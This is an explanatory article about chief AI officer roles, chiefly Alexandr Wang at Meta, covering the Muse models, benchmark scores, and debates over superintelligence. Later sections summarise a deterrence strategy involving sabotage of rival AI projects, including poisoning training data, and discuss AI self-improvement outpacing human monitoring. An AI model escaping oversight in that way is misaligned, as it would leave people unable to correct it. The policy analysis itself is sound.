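# Chief AI officers at technology companies and AI labs

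## What a chief AI officer does, and who holds the title

A chief AI officer is the executive responsible for all of a company's work on artificial intelligence. The job may cover research, products, spending and policy, though some officers control much more of this than others. The role overlaps with two older ones. A chief scientist is the senior researcher who sets a lab's scientific direction, often without managing products or budgets. A chief technology officer (CTO) runs a company's technology and engineering, including AI.

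At an ordinary company, a chief AI officer mostly decides how colleagues should use AI that someone else made. Since 2025 the title has also appeared at companies that train their own large models, where the holder runs the teams that make the AI. The best-known examples are Alexandr Wang at Meta and Joelle Pineau at Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses and governments.

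### Where the title came from

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese web company Baidu, was an early advocate. "You need a chief AI officer," Ng told a dinner of executives in Las Vegas, in a talk that Fortune (2017) covered that January. He compared AI to electricity. A company might sensibly have appointed a chief electricity officer when few people understood the technology, but none would today, which implies that the post of chief AI officer is also temporary. Ng explained his reasoning more fully after leaving Baidu, at an event that VentureBeat reported on. While a technology is immature, he said, it is very hard to "sprinkle" knowledge of it through a whole organization, so a company does better to gather its experts under one leader who can lend their skills to everyone else.

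Kristian Hammond, a Northwestern University professor and chief scientist of the text-generation company Narrative Science, thought this was the wrong place to start. The Drum (2017) contrasted his view with Ng's and quoted his remark that "AI isn't magic." In a Harvard Business Review op-ed, summarized in Northwestern's *Hammond Writes Op-ed on Corporate Misfirings of A.I. Intelligence Teams & Strategy*, Hammond argued that new technology succeeds only where a company already understands the business problem it wants to solve. He thought companies lacked a clear purpose, while Ng thought they lacked expertise. A VentureBeat article (2017) took something from each view. It proposed that the officer's duties include recruiting and keeping AI specialists and helping other executives manage the resulting changes, but warned that the officer would need data, infrastructure and a budget to be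 effective.

The US government later adopted the title on a large scale. President Biden's administration created the post in federal agencies, and at least 57 of them had filled it by July 2024, according to Brookings. The Trump administration kept the post. In a 2025 memorandum, OMB, the White House budget office, told agencies to name a chief AI officer "to champion their agency's AI goals" and gave those without one 60 days to comply. The officer advises the head of the agency and leads work on governance, risk management and adoption, according to National Law Review. The White House recast the officers as "change agents and AI advocates" rather than overseers of bureaucracy, in a fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, which covers government technology.

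The growth among companies is very recent. In IBM's *CEOs are Reshaping C-suite Roles for the AI Era* (2026), 76% of surveyed organizations had a chief AI officer, up from 26% a year earlier. According to the study's executive summary (IBM, 2026), every chief executive who had one expected the officer's influence to grow by 2030. The near-tripling deserves some caution because IBM sells AI services to companies like those it surveys, and the two figures may come from different kinds of respondents. The 26% matches an earlier IBM survey, run with the Dubai Future Foundation and Oxford Economics. That survey also linked the post to a 10% higher return on AI projects, a finding that Mecalux's *26% of organisations already have a Chief AI Officer (CAIO)* (2026) repeats. This is only a correlation, and companies that already do well out of AI may be more likely to appoint someone to run it.

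### The three posts at Meta

On June 30, 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, put the company's AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL). He chose Wang, until then head of the data-labeling company Scale AI, to lead it as Meta's first chief AI officer. Zuckerberg wrote in an internal memo obtained by Fortune (2025) that the division "includes all of our foundations, product, and FAIR teams" along with a new lab for the next generation of models. FAIR, short for Fundamental AI Research, is Meta's long-standing research lab. Its leader, Pineau, had recently resigned, as Fortune's *Meta AI research division boss, face of company's 'open-source' approach* (2025) reported that April.

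Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. In his memo, Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence for everyone," Meta's name for giving every user a highly capable AI of their own. Many people who expect superintelligence think it will come through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same.

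**What each post controls.** Wang has broad authority over the work itself. In August 2025 he divided MSL into four teams, which Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* lists with their leaders. Wang himself directs TBD Lab, a small group that trains the largest models. FAIR remains the main research hub and develops ideas that can later be used in those models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun now reports to Alexandr Wang*. Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of GitHub, took over the team that builds AI into Meta's products. The last team, MSL Infra, manages data centers and GPUs, the chips on which models train. Fortune (2025) reported that by then Wang oversaw thousands of engineers, scientists and product managers.

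Running the machines is a separate job from deciding how many to buy. Meta expects capital expenditure of $130 billion to $145 billion in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) draws on a podcast in which Zuckerberg recalled the discussions behind that spending. He loosely put the amount at $100 billion or $200 billion, and remembered asking his chief AI officer, "Alex, you sure this is going to work?" On this account, the chief executive makes the investment and the chief AI officer has to vouch for it.

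Policy is the vaguest part of the job. Meta's official profile, *Alexandr Wang*, describes Wang's "integral role" in shaping the company's AI vision and in carrying strategic projects "from concept to execution," but doesn't mention lobbying or regulation. But some policy questions are hard to separate from running a lab, such as whether to release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, though its training data and code may stay private.

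A chief scientist has a narrower field, and at Meta two people held that title at once. In July 2025 Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, who had arrived from OpenAI a month earlier, chief scientist of MSL, the new lab central to Meta's plans. Yann LeCun remained chief scientist of FAIR alone, which had become one of four teams. Zhao's post also involved managing staff, since the research principal Yang Song, another recruit from OpenAI, reported to Zhao, according to Çıtak (2025), in *Meta hires OpenAI's Yang Song for MSL research role*.

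**Who reports to whom.** Wang reports to Zuckerberg. Zhao reports to Wang, as did LeCun (Wagner 2025, *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist*). LeCun left the company at the end of 2025 and later criticized Wang in public. The structure below Wang is unusually flat. In January 2026, The Information charted more than 60 leaders and researchers at MSL and found that nearly 30 reported directly to Wang.

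Sources differ on Friedman's position. According to The American Bazaar, which relied on a Business Insider report, Wang's August 2025 memo put most of Meta's senior AI leaders, including Friedman, under Wang. The Information, however, described Wang and Friedman as co-leaders of MSL. Both accounts could be true if Friedman helps run the division day to day while Wang holds the senior title, but they leave some doubt about how far Wang alone is in charge.

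Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor and one of the most cited researchers in computer security, joined MSL in June 2026 as vice-president of AI research, along with colleagues from Virtue AI, the AI security startup she had co-founded. *'The goal is not to replace humans'* (Hale, 2026) called her Meta's new AI research chief, but she was to report to Friedman rather than directly to the chief AI officer, according to Wallstreetcn's *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*. On October 2, 2026, a Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company was letting go of the employees it had hired from Virtue AI and attributed the decision to clashing work styles, *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reported. The spokesperson added that MSL remained focused on safety, alignment and frontier risk. *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고..."AI 안전 연구는 지속* (전, 2026) named Song among the June hires but did not say outright that she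 had left, and her place in the reporting line since then is uncertain.

The CTO, Andrew Bosworth, reports to Zuckerberg and is Wang's peer. The division of responsibilities between their two jobs has changed more than once. In June 2022 Meta broke up its central AI organization and spread the teams among its product groups. LeCun's research team went to Reality Labs, the virtual and augmented reality division that Bosworth ran. (The source is *Meta head of ai jerome pesenti to depart in reorg*, an unofficial copy of a Verge story on thevergetoday.pages.dev.) Three years later Zuckerberg brought the teams back together under Wang.

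In 2026 some of the work went back to the CTO. Meta set up an applied AI engineering organization under Maher Saba, a vice-president from Reality Labs who reports to Bosworth. According to The Decoder's *Meta creates new applied AI engineering division*, which summarized an internal memo, Saba's teams build tools, collect data and run evaluations, and together with MSL they are to create a "data engine" that speeds up the improvement of Meta's models. Data and evaluation are central to building models, so Wang relies on Bosworth's organization for part of what goes into them.

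Chief scientists usually come up through research. Meta's chief scientist, Zhao, was a co-author of the original ChatGPT paper and a key researcher on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. CTOs more often come from engineering management, as Bosworth did after many years at Facebook. Chief AI officers have no settled career path, perhaps because the post combines a scientific job with a commercial one. Wang came from business, having founded Scale AI at 19 and run it until Meta hired him.

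The measure of success also differs. A chief scientist's reputation rests largely on the quality of the research, and a CTO is responsible for whether the company's technology works in general. Wang's success depends more on a single model. In the podcast that Witman covered, Wang recalled that Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, drew him aside several times at a meeting in late 2025 to warn that "this model has to work" and that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms." A research lab can usually survive a disappointing year, but Wang has less room for one because so much money was committed before the result was known.

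### Cohere, and the labs without the title

Cohere appears to divide its posts more simply. The company announced Pineau's appointment in August 2025, together with a $500 million funding round that valued it at $6.8 billion. According to Research Live's *Cohere adds to leadership after $500m funding round*, Pineau was to lead both research and product development, while a new chief financial officer, Francois Chadwick, took finance and business operations. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder, is chief executive. Like Wang, Pineau has a role that covers both science and products, but she has the usual background of a chief scientist, as a professor at McGill University and a former head of FAIR. The scale is also quite different, since the whole funding round is less than 0.5% of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026.

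| Company | Chief AI officer | In post since | Remit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Alexandr Wang | June 2025 | Leads MSL, with its research, model, product and infrastructure teams |
| Cohere | Joelle Pineau | August 2025 | Leads research and product development |

Wang still held the post in late November 2026, when he called for rethinking how the industry develops advanced systems (The New Indian Express, *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control*, 2026).

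An executive can have this kind of power without the title. AI is the whole business at OpenAI and Anthropic, so their chief executives, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, already answer for it, and a separate chief AI officer would largely duplicate their role. Google is more like Meta, since it too has a large older business that AI has to serve. In 2023 it merged its two main AI labs into Google DeepMind and made Demis Hassabis the unit's chief executive. Microsoft did something similar in 2024, when it hired Mustafa Suleyman as chief executive of a new division, Microsoft AI, which was responsible for consumer products such as its Copilot assistant. Zuckerberg made Wang responsible for both research, as Hassabis was, and products, as Suleyman was.

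## Alexandr Wang's work at Meta

### Why Meta hired an outsider

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, its newest generation of freely downloadable language models, to a lukewarm reception, partly because people distrusted its benchmark scores. Meta's team had used different versions for different benchmarks, so the published scores made Llama 4 look better than any one version was. "Results were fudged a little bit," Yann LeCun later told the Financial Times, in an interview that The Decoder covered. Meta also held back the largest version, Llama 4 Behemoth, which it had advertised in April as "one of the smartest LLMs in the world" and still had not released by mid-June, as O'Brien noted in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (2025). LeCun said that Zuckerberg "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization" after the failure, according to Small (2026), in *Ex-Meta AI Chief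 Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’*.

Zuckerberg began asking people outside the company for advice, and messaged Wang on WhatsApp to ask for a call. They talked for about 44 minutes, by Zuckerberg's recollection, and two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's place. According to Witman, its two main principles were "talent density", meaning that Meta needed only a small number of very good people, and a willingness to start from scratch. Zuckerberg was unhappy with the direction of Llama 4. He was ready to rebuild the team and wanted someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave their labs. Zuckerberg and Wang told this story on a podcast released the day Meta launched its new flagship model, so they may have tidied it a little in hindsight.

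On June 12, 2025, Meta announced the deal that brought in Wang. It paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a price that valued the startup at more than $29 billion. Scale stayed independent under an interim chief executive, Jason Droege. Wang took a small group of colleagues to Meta and kept a seat on Scale's board. O'Brien compared the arrangement to deals in which Microsoft, Google and Amazon had hired the leaders of AI startups without formally buying the companies. Along with Wang, Meta got nearly half of one of its suppliers and an agreement to do more business with it.

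Scale had started in 2016 by paying workers to draw boxes around pedestrians and dogs in street photos for self-driving cars. Later it helped developers of language models refine their training data and test the results, and it said its customers included the developers of every leading model, among them OpenAI and Anthropic. Wang therefore probably knew a good deal about what Meta's rivals were buying, though he had not run an AI lab himself.

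### Building the lab

In a memo on June 30, 2025, Zuckerberg put Meta's AI teams under Wang and named 11 researchers Meta had hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as Goldman reported in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* (2025). Some of the offers were rumored to be worth $100 million. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said it felt as if someone were "breaking into our home," and OpenAI began to rework its pay to keep people. Meta was still recruiting in August 2026, when Luke Metz, who had left OpenAI for the startup Thinking Machines and then returned, joined MSL to work directly under Wang, according to *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026).

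In August 2025, Wang divided MSL into four teams, his first large change to the structure he had inherited. In an email to staff, he acknowledged that reorganizations are disruptive but argued that this one would let Meta "reach superintelligence with more velocity over the long term." The analysts Goldman interviewed for *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’* (2025) disagreed about how much the disruption mattered. Daniel Newman of the research firm Futurum Group thought the new team would need "a period of acclimation" before it could build more competitive models. Mike Proulx of Forrester wasn't concerned, because he expected "a lot of pivoting" in such a fast-moving field.

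On October 22, 2025, Meta told staff that it was cutting about 600 jobs at MSL, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Cutting Roughly 600 AI Jobs as Company Aims to Move Faster* (2025). The cuts affected FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams. TBD Lab, which employs many of the expensive recruits, had no cuts, and Meta kept hiring for its superintelligence work, according to Virginia Business' *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025).

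Fortune (2025) observed that Wang's memo to staff presented the cuts as a way to make the team more agile, not as a response to poor returns on that year's AI investment. With a smaller team, he wrote, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision," and each person would be "more load-bearing." He had given Zuckerberg similar advice that spring. Less than a week after the cuts, Meta moved Vishal Shah, who had led its metaverse work for four years, to run AI products under Friedman. Bloomberg's *Meta Shifts Metaverse Executive to AI Following Job Cuts* (2025) described the move as a sign that the company was still working out how to structure its teams.

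In October 2026 Meta raised the lower end of its 2026 capital expenditure forecast by $5 billion, to $135 billion, Gerut reported in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026). It spent $34.9 billion in the third quarter, up from $19.4 billion a year earlier. Meta's rivals are building at a similar pace. Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global, expected capital spending on technology infrastructure to reach $790 billion in 2026, almost double the 2025 total. Meta's share would be a little under a fifth.

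In the Cheeky Pint podcast transcript *Muse Wonder* (2026), Zuckerberg recalled agonizing over this commitment at the end of 2025, when, in his words, "We haven't seen the models yet." By Wang's account, Susan Li warned him during the same period that the model had to work, though he was quoting her from memory most of a year later, after the model had come out.

### From Muse Spark to Muse Wonder

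Wang's lab replaced Llama with a new family of models called Muse. The first were the Muse Spark models, four of which came out in the five months to September 2026. In the quarterly results that Meta (2026) published in October, Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model", which implies that Meta considered the early Muse models less capable than the best available anywhere.

The gap narrowed quickly. On September 2, 2026, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis gave Muse Spark 1.3 a score of 62, at the highest effort setting, on its Intelligence Index, which combines a range of benchmarks into a single score. That put Meta third, behind two of Anthropic's Claude models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026), although only Meta's partners could use that version at the time. Two days later,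 Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index. It dropped a science test that models had largely mastered and gave more weight to questions that developers cannot see in advance, to make the index harder to game. It overhauled the index again in October. Scores from different versions can't be compared, so the 62 shows only Meta's rank that week.

Meta released the Muse app in the United States on September 8, 2026. It is an agent, a program that carries out tasks for its user as well as answering questions. Wang uses his to buy obscure teas from farms in Taiwan and Japan. Muse soon became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store, and Witman cites figures from the research firm Sensor Tower showing 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks. Downloads are a better measure of curiosity than of lasting use, and Meta can promote an app to the billions of people who already use its other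 products. Muse Wonder did not contribute to the app's early success because Meta had not yet released it.

Meta released Muse Wonder on October 12, 2026, in two versions. Developers can pay to build on the standard version, but Meta offers the stronger Muse Wonder Full only to subscribers of its coding tool, Muse Code. In its launch post, *Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta stressed two abilities that matter for an assistant. The model should recall relevant details from earlier conversations and keep working toward a difficult goal by trying other approaches when one fails.

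At launch, Muse Wonder Full scored 56 on the Artificial Analysis index, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, according to *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026). Two weeks later, on October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index, which gives 60% of its weight to questions that are private or have hidden answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 57 on the new version. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next at 50, so Muse Wonder Full can have scored no more than 50.

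Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) reported in November that the standard Muse Wonder scored 44, two points below Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model. The table compares Muse Wonder with several other models on version 5 of the index, each at its maximum effort setting, and lists the average cost of completing one of the index's tasks.

| Model | Company | Score | Cost per task |
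|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 | $6.24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 55 | $1.27 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 | $6.95 |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 36 | $0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 36 | $0.41 |

Muse Wonder costs more to run than GPT-6 Astra and scores 13 points lower. Meta is more competitive among cheaper models, where its small model Muse Ember matches Claude Haiku 5.5 for about a third of the cost. Ember's main weakness is factual knowledge. It answered only 21.1% of the questions on one test correctly, mostly because it declined to answer 64% of them, which also kept its rate of invented answers low. Muse Wonder Full led one of the nine tests in version 5, a test of reasoning over long documents.

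One possible reason Meta's best model slipped when the tests changed is "benchmaxxing," or tuning a model to do well on popular benchmarks at the expense of everything else. Meta had addressed that complaint in its launch post, which compared scores on the kinds of task it had targeted late in training with scores on kinds it had not. Meta found that Muse Wonder Full did better on the untargeted kinds than the trend for Muse Spark 1.3 would predict. This is good evidence that Meta's models are improving, but the comparison included no rival's model.

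Another possible explanation is that Meta had a different goal. Zuckerberg said on the podcast that the company trains its models to be good personal agents, whereas a quarter of the new index consists of scientific work, including research-level physics, which is less important for a personal agent. The two explanations could both be true, and the published scores don't distinguish between them.

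### Wang's critics

On the day Meta announced the appointment, Goldman pointed out that the company had chosen someone who was not a computer scientist to lead its AI scientists, many of whom had already left. LeCun, whom the 2025 changes had placed under Wang, later told the Financial Times more bluntly, "There's no experience with research or how you practice research." He added that Wang did not know what would attract or repel a researcher. But he also said in the interview, which Ngo quoted in *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’* (2026), "He learns fast, he knows what he doesn't know." LeCun had announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to found a startup, and he expected more of Meta's staff to follow.

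LeCun had co-founded Meta's AI lab more than a decade earlier and knew the company's research side as well as anyone, but he was on the losing side of an argument about where AI should go. Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) traced his outburst to that argument, since LeCun does not believe that making language models larger will lead to superintelligence. He had held this view long before Wang arrived, telling a French conference in 2024 that such models "basically cannot do" the reasoning and planning that intelligence requires, or can do them only superficially. He would probably have clashed with anyone Zuckerberg hired to build bigger language models, however experienced.

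Zuckerberg's answer to the complaint about Wang's experience was, in effect, that he wanted a recruiter and builder rather than a researcher. In a June 2025 memo, he called Wang "the most impressive founder of his generation." Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist, took charge of the scientific direction. The Muse models offer some support for this arrangement, because a lab under a non-scientist went from Llama 4 to within reach of the leaders in about 14 months. But ranking well among language models doesn't settle LeCun's larger point, which is about whether language models will ever reach superintelligence.

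Resentment among staff is harder to assess from outside. In an October 2026 Wall Street Journal profile, which appeared in Hebrew as Globes' *המיליארדר ההיפסטר שמאחורי סוכן ה–AI המצליח של מטא* (2026), Meghan Bobrowsky writes that Wang took Muse to the top of the app charts and brought Meta back into the AI race, but angered employees along the way. Two likely reasons are the job cuts that spared TBD Lab and the pay of its staff.

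### Leadership, money and hiring

Money alone can't explain the recovery, since Meta was already spending tens of billions of dollars on data centers when Llama 4 disappointed. Between that model and Muse Wonder, Meta changed its researchers and its organization, and bought even more computing power. Wang was directly involved in the first two changes. He proposed the fresh start, reorganized the teams and protected the small central group when cuts came. Zuckerberg wanted him in large part for recruiting, though it is impossible to know how many researchers came for Wang and how many for the pay.

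The clearest technical judgment attributed to Wang is that Meta needed a strong multimodal program, meaning models that handle images and video as well as text. On the podcast, Zuckerberg said Wang had insisted on this "from the beginning" because people who use Meta's products need those capabilities more than most. Zuckerberg was praising a subordinate at a product launch, but his claim is specific and fits what the Muse app does.

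Other parts of the result depended more on Meta's resources. Meta says Muse Wonder Full handles unfamiliar tasks better because it is built on a larger, stronger base model. The company trained it at Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data center that few companies could afford. Friedman, who runs AI products, deserves as much credit for the app as Wang does.

The outcome is still open by Li's financial standard. Meta's revenue rose 26% in the third quarter of 2026, to $64.6 billion, and its shares gained more than 5% in after-hours trading. Operating profit fell 37%, but it would have risen without a $10 billion legal settlement over young users' safety. Free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, was weaker, falling to negative $2.1 billion from $10.6 billion a year earlier. Nearly all of Meta's revenue in 2025 came from advertising, which Wang does not run and which has so far paid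 for his lab.

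## What Wang has said about superintelligence, safety and open models

### Deterrence by sabotage

Three months before he joined Meta, Wang treated superintelligence mainly as a national security problem. He wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They argued that no great power can safely let a rival pull far ahead in AI, because the rival might become strong enough to dominate everyone else or might lose control of its system and endanger everyone. They concluded that states have good reason to stop a rival's attempt to do so early on.

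"Superintelligence Strategy" called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin by spying on the rival's project. It might then get an insider to tamper with the training data, or openly use hackers to attack a data center's power and cooling systems. Missile strikes would be the last resort. Each government knows that its own project is just as exposed, so each should hold back from a bid for dominance. The paper aimed above all to deter an "intelligence recursion," its term for AI research that runs without people, which is much the same as recursive self-improvement. It also urged governments to keep AI chips and the weights of dangerous models away from terrorists.

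Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that AI progress is much harder to see than missiles. A better algorithm doesn't show up on a satellite photo, so a state could miss a breakthrough or attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfect information, and the original paper had counted on spies to supply much of the information needed. This reply addresses missed breakthroughs better than false alarms, since a spy's partial report might also provoke a needless attack. If the theory is right, Meta's data centers are among the possible targets.

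### "Superintelligence is Arriving"

Wang returned to the subject on November 22, 2026, in an essay on X. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had just announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open for 167 years. Wang wrote in *Superintelligence is arriving* that building an atomic bomb was "a homework problem" by comparison (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026). He now presented the technology itself as the main danger, rather than a rival state as in the 2025 paper.

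Wang started from the claim that models are "clearly going to be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research." He took the Riemann proof as a sign of how quickly machine intelligence is advancing. But skill at proofs may not carry over to AI research, because mathematicians can check a proof by reading it, while testing a new training method takes expensive experiments. Wang partly allowed for this when he listed the remaining obstacles as "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation." By plumbing he presumably meant the software and data that a model needs to get work done. According to The New Indian Express, he also pointed to two years of progress in coding, cybersecurity and AI agents, and those skills are closer than proofs to what AI researchers do.

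He then wrote that it is "hard to imagine" people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement." His reason, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI*, was that AI could advance research faster than humans can understand or monitor it. People can correct a system only if they notice what is wrong with it, and they might not have time to test one generation before it had designed the next. This judgment is plausible, but the Riemann proof isn't evidence for or against it, because Alpöge wrote that he had guided Claude through the proof, so a person was still directing the work.

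Wang found it equally hard to imagine humanity controlling a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). No scale exists for measuring this, so the number is best read as "vastly." The claim also rests on judgment, and it goes further than the one about self-improvement. Limits on self-improvement might slow the process enough for people to keep up, but if nobody can control a system that capable, building it slowly or carefully won't help. Taken literally, this is an argument against ever building one, which conflicts with Wang's role as head of a superintelligence lab.

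Wang criticized "a particular form of lazy thinking" in the industry, the belief that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only open question is how to make it safe. He is right that companies choose what to build, but it is harder to say whether they can coordinate those choices. A month earlier, in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, Forlini (2026) had called Zuckerberg an accelerationist and argued that Meta's releases ended any hope of "pacing" AI development, since coordination fails when one party won't go along.

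Wang also wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." He wanted technology that gives all people more agency. This is a statement of values, so it can't be proved or disproved.

The essay was much clearer about the danger than about the remedy. Wang wanted the industry to depart "meaningfully" from its "default path" and said the next year would matter a great deal. Yet the press accounts quote no law he would support, no cap on computing power and no test result that should make a lab stop. The word "unconstrained" is also vague, because almost any rule would constrain self-improvement somewhat, even one too weak to keep people in charge.

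### How Zuckerberg sees it

Zuckerberg had been more cheerful in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He was surprised that AI developers' talk was "so filled with doom," and did not understand why anyone who expected AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it. He said in an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) that concentrated power worried him more than "any of the specific risks" that others discuss.

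He argued that because people disagree about what is good, a single superintelligence would have to favor some people's values over others' and so could never be benevolent to everyone. He concluded that it is safer to give everyone a superintelligence and let them check one another. He compared this to a court. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win bad cases, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He made the same argument about hacking, since defenders would have the same tools as attackers.

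The comparison works best where defense can keep up with attack. A court also has a judge and rules that both sides obey. Zuckerberg was less sure about biological weapons. He called for "additional humility" there and said Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge. With an engineered disease, the first example could already do great harm.

Wang and Zuckerberg both want people to direct AI and gain power from it, and both think recursive self-improvement could cause people to lose control. They differ on how to respond to the pressure to pursue it. Zuckerberg wrote that a lab that gives self-improvement little computing power "will inherently fall behind." He therefore wanted Meta and its allies to build enough capacity to do some of it and "remain competitive," while committing the "significant majority" to people's own goals. He also thought that an AI directing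 its own goals is not inherently harmful, as long as the balance of power favors people. Wang wanted the industry to leave its default path, and a race in which each lab improves its AI because the others do looks very much like that path.

### The reactions and Wang's reply

The essay had more than 8 million views within half a day, according to a count by The Next Web that Lichtenberg cited. Jon Favreau, President Obama's former chief speechwriter, called it madness, with an expletive, and said elected officials should do everything they could to stop the labs. The conservative commentator Megyn Kelly asked how many more warnings it would take to get an "all-hands-on-deck reaction." Giella reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wanted Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. All three largely accepted Wang's description of the danger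 and concluded that someone other than the labs should deal with it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read weekly newsletter on AI, raised a more basic problem in the wider debate over handing society to AI. "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan," he wrote in *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He thinks that once superintelligence exists, strong forces will push people to let it run things, and that every known alternative looks even worse in some way. Someone who opposes a handover therefore has to explain how people would stay in charge of even a superintelligence that wanted to help them. Wang's essay does not explain this. Mowshowitz thought it would be "kind of insane" to keep building without an answer.

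Wang replied to Favreau the same weekend. He repeated that "this path is not inevitable" and said he was proud of what he and Zuckerberg had done on safety. He wrote that Meta was investing more in safety every day and had "rigorous processes" to make each step safe. He also cited Meta's decision to delay Muse for months and Zuckerberg's call for all labs to spend the vast majority of their computing power on serving people rather than on self-improvement.

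**The processes.** These exist, and Meta has published a good deal about them. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, under which the company assessed the first Muse models, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It sorts models by the harm they could do before safeguards:

| Risk level | What puts a model there | What Meta may do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | It could not substantially contribute to a catastrophe | Release it |
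| High | Releasing it could substantially contribute to one | Release it only after safeguards bring the risk down to moderate |
| Critical | Developing it further could contribute to one, or releasing it would make one possible and no safeguard would prevent that | Continue development only if the risk is within "acceptable levels" |

The newer version has stricter wording. Meta's earlier thresholds covered only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, while the new ones also cover models that would substantially help cause one. One of its loss-of-control scenarios is Wang's main fear, that AI development speeds up until new abilities appear faster than the company can evaluate them.

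The weak point is that Wang is responsible both for producing a model that justifies Meta's spending and for judging whether that model is too dangerous to release. As chief AI officer, he assigns each model's risk level with the director of alignment and risk, whom he supervises, and a release needs his approval. In his August essay, Zuckerberg promised that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria and review whether each release met them. This outside check would help, although Zuckerberg also noted that Meta is a founder-controlled company.

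Meta's published reports offer some support for Wang. They show that the company looked for serious dangers and disclosed an inconvenient one, though Meta itself judged whether its safeguards were good enough. According to the *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, the first Muse model probably reached the high-risk level in chemistry and biology before safeguards. Meta then added several layers of protection and released the model after finding that it refused dangerous requests very reliably. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* assigns the same risk levels to a version that reasons for longer and uses several AI agents at once. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* assesses the next version, which Meta opened to outside developers.

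The delay is harder to attribute to safety. Meta could have used the extra months to add safeguards, but it could also have used them to improve the model, and it badly needed a good one after Llama 4. Wang gave no figure for the growing investment in safety. Seven weeks earlier, Meta had let go of the security specialists it hired from Virtue AI, though it said its safety work would continue.

Zuckerberg's proposal on computing power is a weaker safeguard than Wang made it sound. Wang left out the part about spending enough on self-improvement to remain competitive. By Zuckerberg's own reasoning, the balance of power depends on how much intelligence each side gets from its chips. He suggested that a self-improving system might learn to get 100 times as much from each gigawatt. At that rate, a system running on 1% of the world's computing power would match the other 99% combined. Customers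 could have the vast majority of the chips and still be outmatched, unless the system's discoveries quickly reached their models too. Zuckerberg saw this danger and hoped that several labs would reach self-improvement at about the same time and check one another, but he admitted that there may be no way to count on such systems being benevolent.

### From Llama to Muse Spark Open

Meta built its reputation in AI on open-weight models. In 2024 Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future" because it would keep power from concentrating in a few companies (Fortune, 2025). He also said that year that a large enough jump in capabilities might make release unsafe. By the summer of 2025, soon after Wang arrived, Zuckerberg was more guarded, promising in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* to be "careful about what we choose to open source."

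Wang's lab released its first model, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026. Fortune (2026) noted that it was mainly an in-house tool and that few people could use it outside Meta's products. According to The Decoder, Wang said there were "plans to open-source future versions." The Decoder also suggested that Meta's huge spending on AI had to start paying for itself.

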